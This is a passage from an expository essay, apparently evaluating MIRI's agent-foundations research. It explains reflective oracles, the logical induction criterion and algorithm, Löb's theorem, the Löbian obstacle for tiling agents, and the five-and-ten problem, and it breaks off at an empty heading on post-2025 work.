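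The 2015 construction assumes causal decision theory, so the agent needs to know what would happen after each action. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it has a program for working this out. Their theorem therefore doesn't address the agenda's question about logical counterfactuals, because the answer is one of the inputs. Causal decision theory also leads their agents to defect against exact copies of themselves in a single prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The Google group's agents cooperate in the same situation because they reason differently about what an action is evidence for, and philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is right.

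### How well-posed the problem was

The grain of truth problem was precisely stated except for the requirement that the class of strategies be "reasonably large". Without that requirement, a small class of prisoner's dilemma strategies would count as a solution. But a class containing every computable strategy is hard to call small, and researchers knew from the impossibility theorems exactly which combinations of properties to give up on.

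The problem also had a test of success that did not depend on anyone's taste, because a proposed solution could be checked against the published conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2016 paper, found that it did not meet those conditions, even though its title announced a formal solution. Aaronson had found this sort of external check lacking in MIRI's work. The correction was published nine years after the paper, a delay that may have more to do with how few people work on the problem than with the problem itself.

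These results have much less bearing on real systems. Leike and colleagues described their solution as purely theoretical and suggested only that approximating it might lead to practical methods. The Google paper argues that its agents are a useful idealisation of present-day AI agents because models trained on text and behaviour, like its agents, predict actions and observations together. But this connection is an analogy, and the theorems are about agents with an oracle that nobody can build.

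Game theorists posed the grain of truth problem, so its solution is better evidence that MIRI's researchers could solve a clear problem than that they could formulate one. The reflective oracle, however, came from a question that had no agreed formal statement. Fallenstein and colleagues were asking how an agent could treat other agents as ordinary parts of its world. They were not trying to find a grain of truth, and their 2015 paper does not discuss the problem, but the definition they arrived at supplied what had been missing for a solution.

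## Theorems about uncertainty in mathematics: logical induction

A solution to the grain of truth problem had to satisfy conditions that Kalai and Lehrer published in 1993, but nobody had published comparable conditions for logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in a paper accompanying MIRI's *New report* (2015) that there was still "no satisfactory theory" of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution as a major obstacle. It proposed a definition of good reasoning about unproved mathematics, gave an algorithm that meets the definition, and proved consequences of the definition.

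Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an introduction to the subject, by asking for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. Nobody can compute it, but it seems sensible to assign a probability of one in ten, rather than nine in ten, to its being a 7, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why.

### Why probability theory gives no answer

Probability theory requires certainty from someone who knows the Rube Goldberg machine because $\Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, for example, then this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit too. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

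The usual argument for the rules of probability has the same flaw. Bruno de Finetti defended the rules by showing that if someone's betting odds break them, a bookmaker can place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to take that person's money. But a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, by this standard only someone who knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs is rational.

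The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule about $A$ and $B$ should apply only once the reasoner has proved that one implies the other. This removes the forced certainty, but it doesn't determine what probability the reasoner should use before finding a proof. In an example from MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), an agent has to sort some data and wants to know which of two standard methods, quicksort or mergesort, would be faster. Running both to compare them would waste the time it is trying to save. The agent knows that quicksort is usually faster, but probability theory has no rule for how much weight to give that fact in this case.

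One could also ignore logic and treat "$\phi$" and "not $\phi$" as labels for two unrelated variables. Soares (2016) agrees in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that this avoids the forced certainty, but points out that such probabilities would not help anyone reason about the statements.

### Two wishes and two methods

Without a theory, researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have and tried to find out which were possible. In April 2016 MIRI singled out two, the first being that the reasoner should respect logical relations. For example, "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most one, even before anyone can run the program. The second was that the reasoner should learn frequencies. After seeing that the digits of pi tend to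 be evenly distributed, it should assign a probability of roughly 10% to a distant digit being a 7.

Work on logical relations could start from an existing definition. In 1964 Haim Gaifman called probabilities *coherent* if, among other things, they are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every contradiction, and never higher for a statement than for its consequences. Some algorithms produce probabilities that become coherent in the limit, but this does little to constrain the probabilities along the way. A reasoner could give 100% to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until the program finishes, and only then correct itself.

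*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, adds conditions for the time before the limit. They apply to sequences of sentences that a fast program can write out, and they concern the probability of the $n$th sentence at time $n$:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence provably implies the next, the probabilities converge.
- If the sentences come in threes, and exactly one of each three is provably true, the three probabilities approach a sum of 1.

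The reasoner must meet these conditions even when the proofs are far too long for it to have found. The paper included an algorithm that meets the conditions.

Frequencies were harder to turn into a precise test. In 2014 Garrabrant proposed one, the *Benford test*, in which an algorithm assigns probabilities to whether numbers in a sequence begin with the digit 1. The sequence grows too fast for anyone to compute those numbers. If their leading digits follow Benford's law, a pattern common in fast-growing sequences, the probabilities should approach $\log_{10} 2$, about 30%. Garrabrant and his collaborators tried for about six months without finding an algorithm that passed.

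*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, came out of this work. Soares describes the setting roughly as follows. A computer runs every possible program a little at a time and announces each result as it arrives, for example, that machine 37 has halted with output 1. The reasoner has to predict late results from early ones, and may wait arbitrarily long for an answer.

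A standard method is to average many forecasters and give more weight to those with good records. This can fail when answers take a long time to arrive. Suppose a thousand consecutive questions all depend on whether one distant digit is even, so the right probability for each is one half. If the digit turns out to be even, a forecaster that was certain of "even" is credited with a thousand successes for one lucky guess, and its predictions then dominate the average. The paper describes an environment designed to cause this failure, and Soares says that gradually giving old results less weight does not fix it. The new algorithm instead scores forecasters on sparse selections of their predictions, spaced widely enough that one lucky guess doesn't count a thousand times. If one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions, the algorithm's predictions approach them, though the paper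 gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

MIRI reported that the methods for respecting logical relations did not seem to help with frequencies, or vice versa. Soares conceded to the referees that neither paper was especially compelling alone. He was interested in the clash between the simplest methods for the two tasks, and he says attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

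Garrabrant had been trying to do both since 2015. In February 2016 he noticed that a reasoner who fails at either task can lose unlimited money to a suitable gambler. Two months later, MIRI's announcement still described the combination as an open problem.

### The definition

The definition of logical induction uses a market in mathematical statements. A share in $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. On day $n$ the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ for every sentence $\phi$, and must buy or sell shares at that price. The definition also needs a source of proofs and some traders.

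Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a growing sequence of finite sets $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \ldots$ of sentences. For example, $D_n$ might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

A *trader* is a program that places orders every day. On day $n$ its order has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_1)) + \cdots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_k)),$$

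which means buying $\xi_i$ shares of each $\phi_i$ at the current price, or selling if $\xi_i$ is negative. The quantities may depend on all prices up to that day, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. The trader is *efficiently computable* if it can write down its order for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Many shares will remain unsettled for a long time, so the definition also needs a way to value them. A *world* makes every sentence either true or false and follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". On day $n$ the worlds still in play are those in which every sentence in $D_n$ is true. Write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the set of these worlds, and $\mathbb{W}(\ldots)$ for the value of a trader's holdings in the world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader *exploits* the market if the set

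$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a limit to how much the trader could ever have lost, and no limit to how much it could have gained. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and a computable series of such prices is a *logical inductor*.

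A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, $\phi$ and $\psi$, such that "$\phi$ or $\psi$" can be proved but neither sentence can be proved alone. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is proved, the shares are together worth at least \$10 in every remaining world. If the reasoner kept selling at those prices, the trader would exploit the market.

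The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of de Finetti's standard. It forbids only unlimited winnings at limited risk by methods that a fast program could carry out, so a bookmaker who knows a digit of pi can still win a dollar from a logical inductor.

Traders' orders have to change continuously with prices because a sentence can refer to its own price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. If its orders change continuously, there must be such a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells.

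### Why theorems cannot stay cheap

Suppose a fast program writes out theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \ldots$ that are easy to state but increasingly hard to prove. A proof of the first appears on day 1, of the second on day 10, of the third on day 100, and so on. Suppose also that the reasoner repeatedly charges 90 cents or less for $\phi_n$ on day $n$.

A trader might respond by buying a share every time. If the price were 90 cents every day, it would have spent \$900 by day 1,000, when only four of its theorems have proofs. If the proofs so far don't rule out the other 996 all being false, the trader could still have lost \$896. This possible loss keeps growing, so the trader doesn't exploit the market, even though every share it owns will eventually pay.

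A more cautious trader never holds more than one unsettled share. It buys one for 90 cents or less, waits for the proof, and only then buys another. Each settled share brings in at least 10 cents. After $k$ of them, with one more share outstanding, the trader's position in dollars is at least

$$0.1k - 0.9$$

in every remaining world. It can never be down by more than 90 cents, after nine settled shares it cannot be down at all, and after a thousand it is at least \$99.10 ahead. Its losses have a limit and its gains don't, so it exploits the market.

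A logical inductor cannot allow this, so the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is 90 cents or less only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents, with a profit of one cent per share, and for any other price below a dollar. The price therefore approaches \$1, even though the proof of $\phi_n$ may not appear until long after day $n$.

To satisfy the continuity requirement, the trader could buy a full share at 90 cents and smoothly reduce its order to nothing as the price rises to 95 cents, still holding no more than one unsettled share in total. It would then make at least 5 cents on each share.

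The trader buys whatever the program writes out, so it doesn't need a way to work out why the theorems are true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them, and the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. But the cautious trader may have to wait billions of days between purchases, and the criterion sets no deadline for its profits, so the argument shows that the price will rise but not when.

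### How the algorithm sets its prices

The criterion would be useless if no computable prices could meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process some do, by constructing an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets prices against them:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all efficiently computable traders, taking more of them into account each day.
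2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number $b$, it makes a version that scales down any order that could bring the trader's total losses above $b$ dollars. A trader that exploits a market has some limit to its losses, so a large enough cap never affects it.
3. **Combine them.** It adds all the versions together into one large trader, the "trading firm", and gives the version of trader $k$ with cap $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm can never lose more than $\sum_k \sum_b b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$ dollars. If any trader had unlimited gains, a fixed fraction of them would go to the firm, so the firm would have unlimited gains too.
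4. **Find prices that leave the firm with nothing to gain.** It looks for prices at which the firm either does not want to trade or wants only trades that cannot make money, such as buying a share for a full dollar.

For a simple case of the last step, suppose two traders trade shares of one sentence at a price of $p$ dollars. One thinks the sentence is worth 80 cents and orders $3(0.8 - p)$ shares. The other thinks it is worth 40 cents and orders $0.4 - p$ shares. Together they order $2.8 - 4p$ shares, which is zero at 70 cents. At that price the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3.

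When there are many sentences, a rule can raise each sentence's price if the firm would buy and lower it if the firm would sell, always keeping the price between 0 and 1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under it. Reflective oracles exist for a similar reason, with the oracle's random answers serving the purpose that continuity serves here. Taylor worked on both constructions.

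A computer can find such prices only approximately, so on day $n$ the algorithm searches until it finds prices at which the firm cannot gain more than $2^{-n}$ dollars. The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to at most one dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the theorems have proofs like the one about cheap theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that the prices lack some good property, then describe a trader that would get rich as a result.

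The prices converge, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense.

The theorems also constrain prices before the limit. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input $n$, running the program proves it. By the argument about theorems that are easy to generate, the price of "the output on $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" on day $n$ approaches \$1, however long the program takes to run. The sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approaches \$1. If exactly three of every seven sentences in a series are true, the sum of their seven prices approaches \$3, even while it is too early to tell which three are true.

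Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of pi to show that logical inductors learn frequencies. They take the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that these digits can't be computed in practice. The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which the frequency of 7 differs from one in ten. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition.

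A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. But a forecaster can give the right probabilities and still look badly calibrated. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a block are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. The right probability for each statement is one half, yet after a billion true statements in a row, a forecaster that gave that probability would have a very poor record. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved a more limited form of calibration. Among statements that a logical inductor prices near 80 cents on their assigned day, the proportion of true ones approaches about 80% if it converges, and otherwise keeps returning to about 80%.

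"Logical Induction" notes that calibration is easy to fake, since a forecaster can improve a poor record by labeling some certainties as 80% likely. A stronger theorem rules out any lasting bias that a fast program could detect from the prices, again provided the relevant averages converge.

Some sentences are *independent*, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them. Their prices settle strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar in total and end up with unlimited shares in a sentence that no proof will refute.

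One consequence is that, for any computable function $f$, the day-$n$ price of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols" approaches \$1 as $n$ grows. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches \$1, because the axioms, if consistent, cannot prove it.

Logical inductors can also predict observations. Their limiting prices for strings of bits are always at least a fixed positive fraction of the probabilities given by the universal mixture in Solomonoff induction. Soares says that applying Solomonoff's method to logical sentences in the obvious way fails, because Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms and the method gives their conjunction probability zero. A logical inductor gives their conjunction a positive probability.

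Finally, a logical inductor can have accurate probabilities about its own prices. For a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall. The self-trust theorem says, very roughly, that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

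A logical inductor's current probability for $\phi$, conditional on its later giving $\phi$ a probability above 95%, should be at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, because with a sharp one the inequality would fail for sentences about the later probability itself. Gödel and others had shown that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems that rely only on formal proof. The theorem shows that a probabilistic reasoner can have a weaker form of self-trust.

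### What the theorems do not provide

All these guarantees hold in the limit or eventually, and the theorems give no useful bound on how long that takes. One theorem shows that if two markets' prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would therefore still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero.

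"Logical Induction" asks in its introduction how much Yitang Zhang's 2014 theorem about gaps between primes should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The logical induction criterion cannot settle this, since it allows any probability on any given day. It can rule out getting such questions systematically wrong forever.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They defined efficiency by polynomial time mainly because it is mathematically convenient, and a stricter definition would give faster but less capable inductors. The algorithm also has no way to focus its computation on the few sentences that matter to a decision, as an agent would want to do if it had to choose between two actions by noon.

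The criterion also does not provide a theory of logical counterfactuals. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with the axioms gives prices that also form a logical inductor. But once the price of a sentence reaches zero, conditioning on it gives the same $0/0$ as in the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant and colleagues set the ratio to 1 by convention, so every sentence then has conditional probability 1. This is convenient for their proofs but does not help the agent decide which bill to take.

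Soares had a broader reason for thinking that logical uncertainty mattered to real AI systems. In his framing, a function takes an AI system's next action and returns how good the world would be if the system took it. The system has to find an action for which this function is high, without the time to compute it exactly, so Soares regards the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. He expected a theory of it to help engineers understand how advanced systems reason, much as ordinary probability theory helps them understand present ones. The theorems do not cover any part of this route to real systems. They apply to an idealised reasoner with unlimited time, and an engineer would need to know how a particular system behaves with the time it has.

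### Whether the criterion passed an independent test

People who write a definition and its solution together can adjust the definition to fit the solution. Logical induction's inventors might therefore have chosen their question because they could answer it.

Garrabrant and colleagues have a good reply. They list seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, many of them decades old. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. A selection of the list:

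| Property | Early proposal | Do logical inductors have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can calculate the probabilities | 1950 | Yes, by design |
| Nobody can exploit the reasoner in practice | 1967 | Yes, by design, for efficient traders |
| Probabilities are coherent in the limit | 1964 | Yes |
| Probabilities respect logical relations before there are proofs | 1950 | Yes, eventually |
| Without better information, probabilities follow frequencies | 1967 | Yes, eventually |
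| No extreme probabilities without proof | 1962 | In the limit, though not on every day |
| The reasoner trusts its future judgement | 1902 | Yes, eventually |
| Seeing every instance of a general law leads to certainty of the law | 1964 | No |
| The reasoner thinks about what its decisions require | 1967 | No |
| Sensible answers about impossible suppositions | 1990 | Unclear |

Anyone can check the proof that this one condition implies so many properties. Not every definition could have met the whole list, because some desirable properties conflict. Sawin and Demski had already proved that no computable method can become certain of every general law for which it has seen every instance while also avoiding unfounded extremes and remaining even weakly coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give up the certainty about general laws.

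There is still some room for doubt, because "Logical Induction" chooses both which properties to list and how to formalize each one. It turns "well calibrated" into a theorem with an exception for averages that never converge, and "no extreme probabilities" into a claim about the limit. The paper acknowledges that people may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of the properties.

The best evidence that researchers did not simply adjust the target is that, before 2016, Garrabrant had set the Benford test, which nobody could yet pass, and inductive coherence already had a precise definition. Logical inductors satisfy the conditions of inductive coherence and learn the right frequencies for sequences that look random to them, which is what the Benford test was meant to check. So researchers could test the new criterion against problems they had already stated precisely, even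 though nobody had a definite statement of the whole problem.

People outside MIRI also knew the question. Aaronson noted in *Stuff That's Happened* that the paper addressed something readers had repeatedly raised in his blog's comments, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit his earlier argument that a solution would have to involve computational complexity. This familiarity with the question doesn't show that people outside MIRI accepted the paper's answer. The theorems don't show that the criterion is the only reasonable one, or that a good reasoner with a fixed amount of time should resemble a logical inductor.

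### From prices to decisions and explanations

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies similar ideas to choice. Its agent faces a series of decisions, such as bets on digits of pi or games against other agents, and cannot work out everything relevant to them. In place of traders, the theory has hypotheses, each of which recommends options and predicts a reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. The paper proves that such agents learn to value a lottery at its average payoff, even if the lottery only looks random, and describes the strategies they can settle on when they play one another. Like logical induction, the theory describes long-run behavior.

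The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has looked for a different way to reason under logical uncertainty. A logical inductor may assign high probability to theorems from a source because of the source's record, without any argument for why they are true. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu sought estimates based on arguments. Mathematicians often begin by treating two quantities as unrelated, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages, and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection. The paper calls such reasoning a *heuristic argument* and leaves making it fully precise as an open problem.

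Christiano's conjecture about neural networks, which Aaronson offered as a model of a good question, belongs to this line of work. It is a "no-coincidence" conjecture because the property it concerns would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network.

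## Problems that were stated but not solved: successors and counterfactuals

Reflective oracles and logical induction both gave researchers results they could build on. Work on two other topics from the 2014 agenda, Vingean reflection and logical counterfactuals, mostly led to proofs that the natural approaches fail. Many of those proofs rest on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

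### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system that can reason about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for "the system has a proof of $P$". It would be convenient if the system could prove $\Box P \to P$ for every sentence $P$, meaning that whatever it can prove is true. Löb showed that a system can prove this only for sentences it can prove anyway:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

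The argument uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$". Suppose the system can prove $\Box P \to P$.

1. If $L$ has a proof, the system can also prove $\Box L \to P$, because that is what $L$ amounts to.
2. If $L$ has a proof, the system can check it, and so can prove $\Box L$.
3. Putting these together, if $L$ has a proof, then so does $P$.
4. By the assumption, $P$ is then true. So the system has shown $\Box L \to P$.
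5. But $\Box L \to P$ is just $L$, so the system has proved $L$.
6. It can therefore prove $\Box L$, and by step 4 it can prove $P$.

If $P$ is a contradiction, $\Box P \to P$ means that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency can therefore prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The difficulty extends beyond the agents that MIRI studied. The argument needs only a few rules about the box, and these also hold in many theories where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". A logic of knowledge, for example, normally has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences like $L$, it would know everything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this fault in several standard logics used to model agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy,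 and proposes two replacements.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft paper on "tiling agents", agents that build successors like themselves, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Their basic agent acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal $G$. Suppose it is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Let $b$ stand for "the successor takes action $b$". The first agent knows that the successor acts only on proofs:

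$$b \to \Box(b \to G).$$

To approve the successor, it needs to show $b \to G$ for every action the successor might take. The missing step is

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G),$$

and by Löb's theorem the system can prove this only if it can already prove $b \to G$. So the first agent has to verify every possible action itself before it can hand over the decision. If its designers instead add the missing step as an axiom for all sentences, the system becomes inconsistent and will "prove" that any action is safe.

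This problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, also applies to an agent that rewrites its own code, and even to one that leaves a decision until tomorrow, because for an embedded agent a future self is just another part of the environment. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to a sequence of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. They should all continue, but an agent can fail to trust the next one even though both use the same formal system. Whether it trusts the next one depends on the order in which the agents search for proofs.

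### Ways around the obstacle, and what they cost

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system if its own system can prove the weaker one sound. But each generation's proof system is then weaker than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft already included two ways to avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes both as giving an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none is weaker than a level fixed at the start.

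One of them, "Marcello's waterfall", lets every agent trust a successor whose formal system differs slightly from its own. But this trust leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Today's agent can show that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone presses the button. It trusts such proofs, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

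A modified version, the "consistency waterfall", avoids the paradox by limiting trust to proofs about goals whose failure would show up at a definite time. "The reactor never overheats" is such a goal, but "someone eventually builds the bridge" is not, because no single day without a bridge proves failure.

The draft's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, splits the goal into separate requirements for each moment. An agent trusts its successors about later moments but not about the decision it faces now, so it cannot pass that decision on forever. This construction also limits the goals that can be expressed. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a more powerful version that allows a goal such as "do this eventually, but take your time before setting a deadline", though some goals remain difficult to express.

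By this point researchers had solved the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as stated. *Vingean Reflection*, a post written after a MIRI summer workshop, reports that they were still unhappy with the solutions, but that their dissatisfaction "seems insufficiently articulated". The participants therefore drew up stricter tests:

- **The notebook problem.** An agent proves a difficult theorem, runs out of memory and writes the theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and can conclude that it once had a proof. By Löb's theorem, it cannot go from there to the theorem itself.
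- **The imitation problem.** An agent faces a decision that takes a lot of computation, and sees an exact copy of itself make the same decision. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety. Can it save time by doing what the copy did?
- **The suicide problem.** An agent with a strict safety requirement cannot prove that it will be safe in the future. Can it avoid concluding that it should destroy or replace itself?

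Polymorphic agents pass the suicide test but fail the imitation test, and the waterfall agents fail both. Yudkowsky thought polymorphic agents failed the suicide test in spirit, since they trust future versions of themselves only because those versions are in the future. Nik Weaver proposed a system in which a proof that the agent has a proof of $P$ is enough for it to act on $P$, but not to believe $P$ outright. This handles the notebook problem, but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle.

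One reader objected that an agent shouldn't pass the imitation test. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was, without anyone having checked. The post's author then required the copy to have worked out the decision for itself. The correction was sensible, but it shows that the researchers were still settling what a solution should do.

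*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* rejects the problem. Anyone who uses a logic must already believe, from outside it, that its proofs are reliable. An agent with this belief about its own logic can extend it to another agent's proofs, and the obstacle disappears. This is a fair description of how mathematicians trust one another. But a designer still has to specify how the outside belief affects what the agent does, and the procrastination paradox shows that an agent can trust its successors without contradiction and still never do its job.

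### How an agent proves that it should take five dollars

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent making a single choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could avoid the $0/0$ by searching for proofs of what each action would lead to instead of using probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a program.

Let $A$ be the agent's output and $U$ the money it receives. The universe is a program that returns 10 if $A = 10$ and 5 if $A = 5$. The agent, which knows both programs, spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

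$$(A = 5 \to U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \to U = y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks harmless, since the five is never worth more. But consider the sentence

$$P: \quad (A = 5 \to U = 5) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \to U = 0).$$

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five, so $A = 5$.
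3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. "$A = 10$" is false. In ordinary logic, "if $X$ then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This reasoning used only the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it and prove $\Box P \to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
7. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

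The agent has made no logical mistake. It can also prove, directly from the universe's program, that taking the ten would yield 10. Together with $P$, this implies only that the agent won't take the ten, which is true. The problem is using the "if … then" of logic to compare actions, because every such statement about an action the agent won't take is true.

A different search order can help. An agent that looks for any proofs about its actions, shortest first, will take the ten here, because it is easy to prove what this universe does. But if someone makes the universe's program harder to analyse without changing its behaviour, the misleading proof hardly gets longer and may now be the shortest.

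Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can apply the same reasoning to the 95% case. And if it avoids $0/0$ only by allowing for hardware faults, it may judge an action by the fault's effects. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always turns left, even though right may be better, because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many harmful things as well.

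An agent can also force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. It then learns what happens when it acts unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but a policy of stealing would lose the applicant the job.

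### Why logical induction did not remove the difficulty

Logical inductors learn not to make systematic mistakes about mathematics, so one might expect them to learn what taking the ten would lead to. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explained why they need not. His agent faces the choice repeatedly. On day $n$ its utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. It takes the five if

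$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10),$$

and the ten otherwise, with a logical inductor supplying both expectations. One would like the agent to settle on the ten, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The trouble comes from bets that are void unless a condition holds. Suppose a trader bets heavily that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, and the bet is void if it takes the five. This lowers the expected value of taking the ten to, say, 0.2. The agent compares 0.2 with 0.5 and takes the five. The bet is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same tomorrow. A trader with the correct opinion makes no money by betting against it, because that bet is void too. Under the logical induction criterion, mistaken beliefs are corrected only when they lose money, so beliefs about actions the agent never takes can stay wrong.

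A commenter on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it, replied that this first obstacle doesn't arise for idealised agents with a halting oracle, or for their counterparts in provability logic. cousin_it added that these agents don't need the usual safeguard, the "chicken rule", which tells an agent to take any action it can prove it won't take. On this view, the obstacle comes from approximating the ideal agent. That is a useful clue about where to look, but an embedded agent has to rely on approximations because it is smaller than its world.

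Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns commitment. Alice does best in the card game by following the policy she would have chosen before seeing her card. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, proposed in 2009, makes this a general rule. The agent uses its original beliefs to work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. This is simple enough when the agent learns what card it has. But if it learns something by computing it, such as a digit of pi, its original beliefs are those of a logical inductor that has done hardly any computation, and they can be almost anything.

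### Work on trust since 2025

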